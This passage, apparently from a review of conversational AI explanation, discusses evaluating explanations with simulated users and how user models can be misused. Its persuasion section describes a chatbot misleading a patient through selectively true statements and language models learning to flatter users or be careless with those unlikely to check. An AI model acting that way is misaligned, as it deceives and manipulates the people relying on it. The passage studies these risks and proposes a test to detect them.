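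Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people with the same training will steer the conversation differently, so researchers can't easily repeat a run or change only one factor. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people to some extent, while keeping practical measures such as whether developers find faults faster. The results from the chemistry students are a reason not to rely on these stand-ins, since a simulated beginner who reasons like an expert will make almost any explanation look successful. Ratings by language models have a similar weakness. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people given the explanations that language models rated more highly did no better than people who learned without explanations, because the ratings didn't account for how complex the explanations were for the task.

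Another objection is that a conversation, unlike a chart of feature weights, leaves nothing that other people can inspect. Kim and colleagues answer that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. Coworkers could then compare what they learned, but a summary by the same model can repeat its mistakes, so someone still has to check it against the model's behaviour.

### Using the same information to persuade

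A record of what someone believes is as useful for persuading them as for explaining things to them. *Language Models Model Us* points out that a successful deceiver needs a good model of the listener, because one unbelievable statement can lose the listener's trust. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth warn that others could use their steering method for targeted persuasion or misinformation.

For the planning robot Fetch, the difference is a rule that every correction must bring the user's beliefs closer to the robot's own. Without that rule, the same search would find the smallest set of statements, true or false, that persuades the user. Even with the rule, Fetch may stop as soon as the user agrees and leave the user's other mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a hospital wanted its chatbot to discourage further tests, and the user model recorded that Joyce mistakes the percentages for shares of her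 risk. The chatbot could truthfully tell her that 22.1 points come from indigestion and let her conclude that most of her risk is just an upset stomach.

A language model can learn to exploit what it infers about a user without anyone intending it. Choi and colleagues note that developers train language models on people's ratings, which rewards a model for working out what each person wants to hear. A model that has inferred a user's opinions can agree with them, and one that has inferred that a user won't check the answer can be careless without the user noticing. Their rule of thumb is that an adaptation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would approve of it. Joyce, for example, would approve of a chatbot using shorter sentences for her, but not of it relying on her misreading.

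Developers can test whether a system gives less accurate answers to people who would not notice an error. They can ask it the same question with user models that differ only in whether the person would notice, then compare the answers' accuracy. Explanations for a novice and an expert should differ in vocabulary, length and starting point, but the novice's version should not contain more mistakes.
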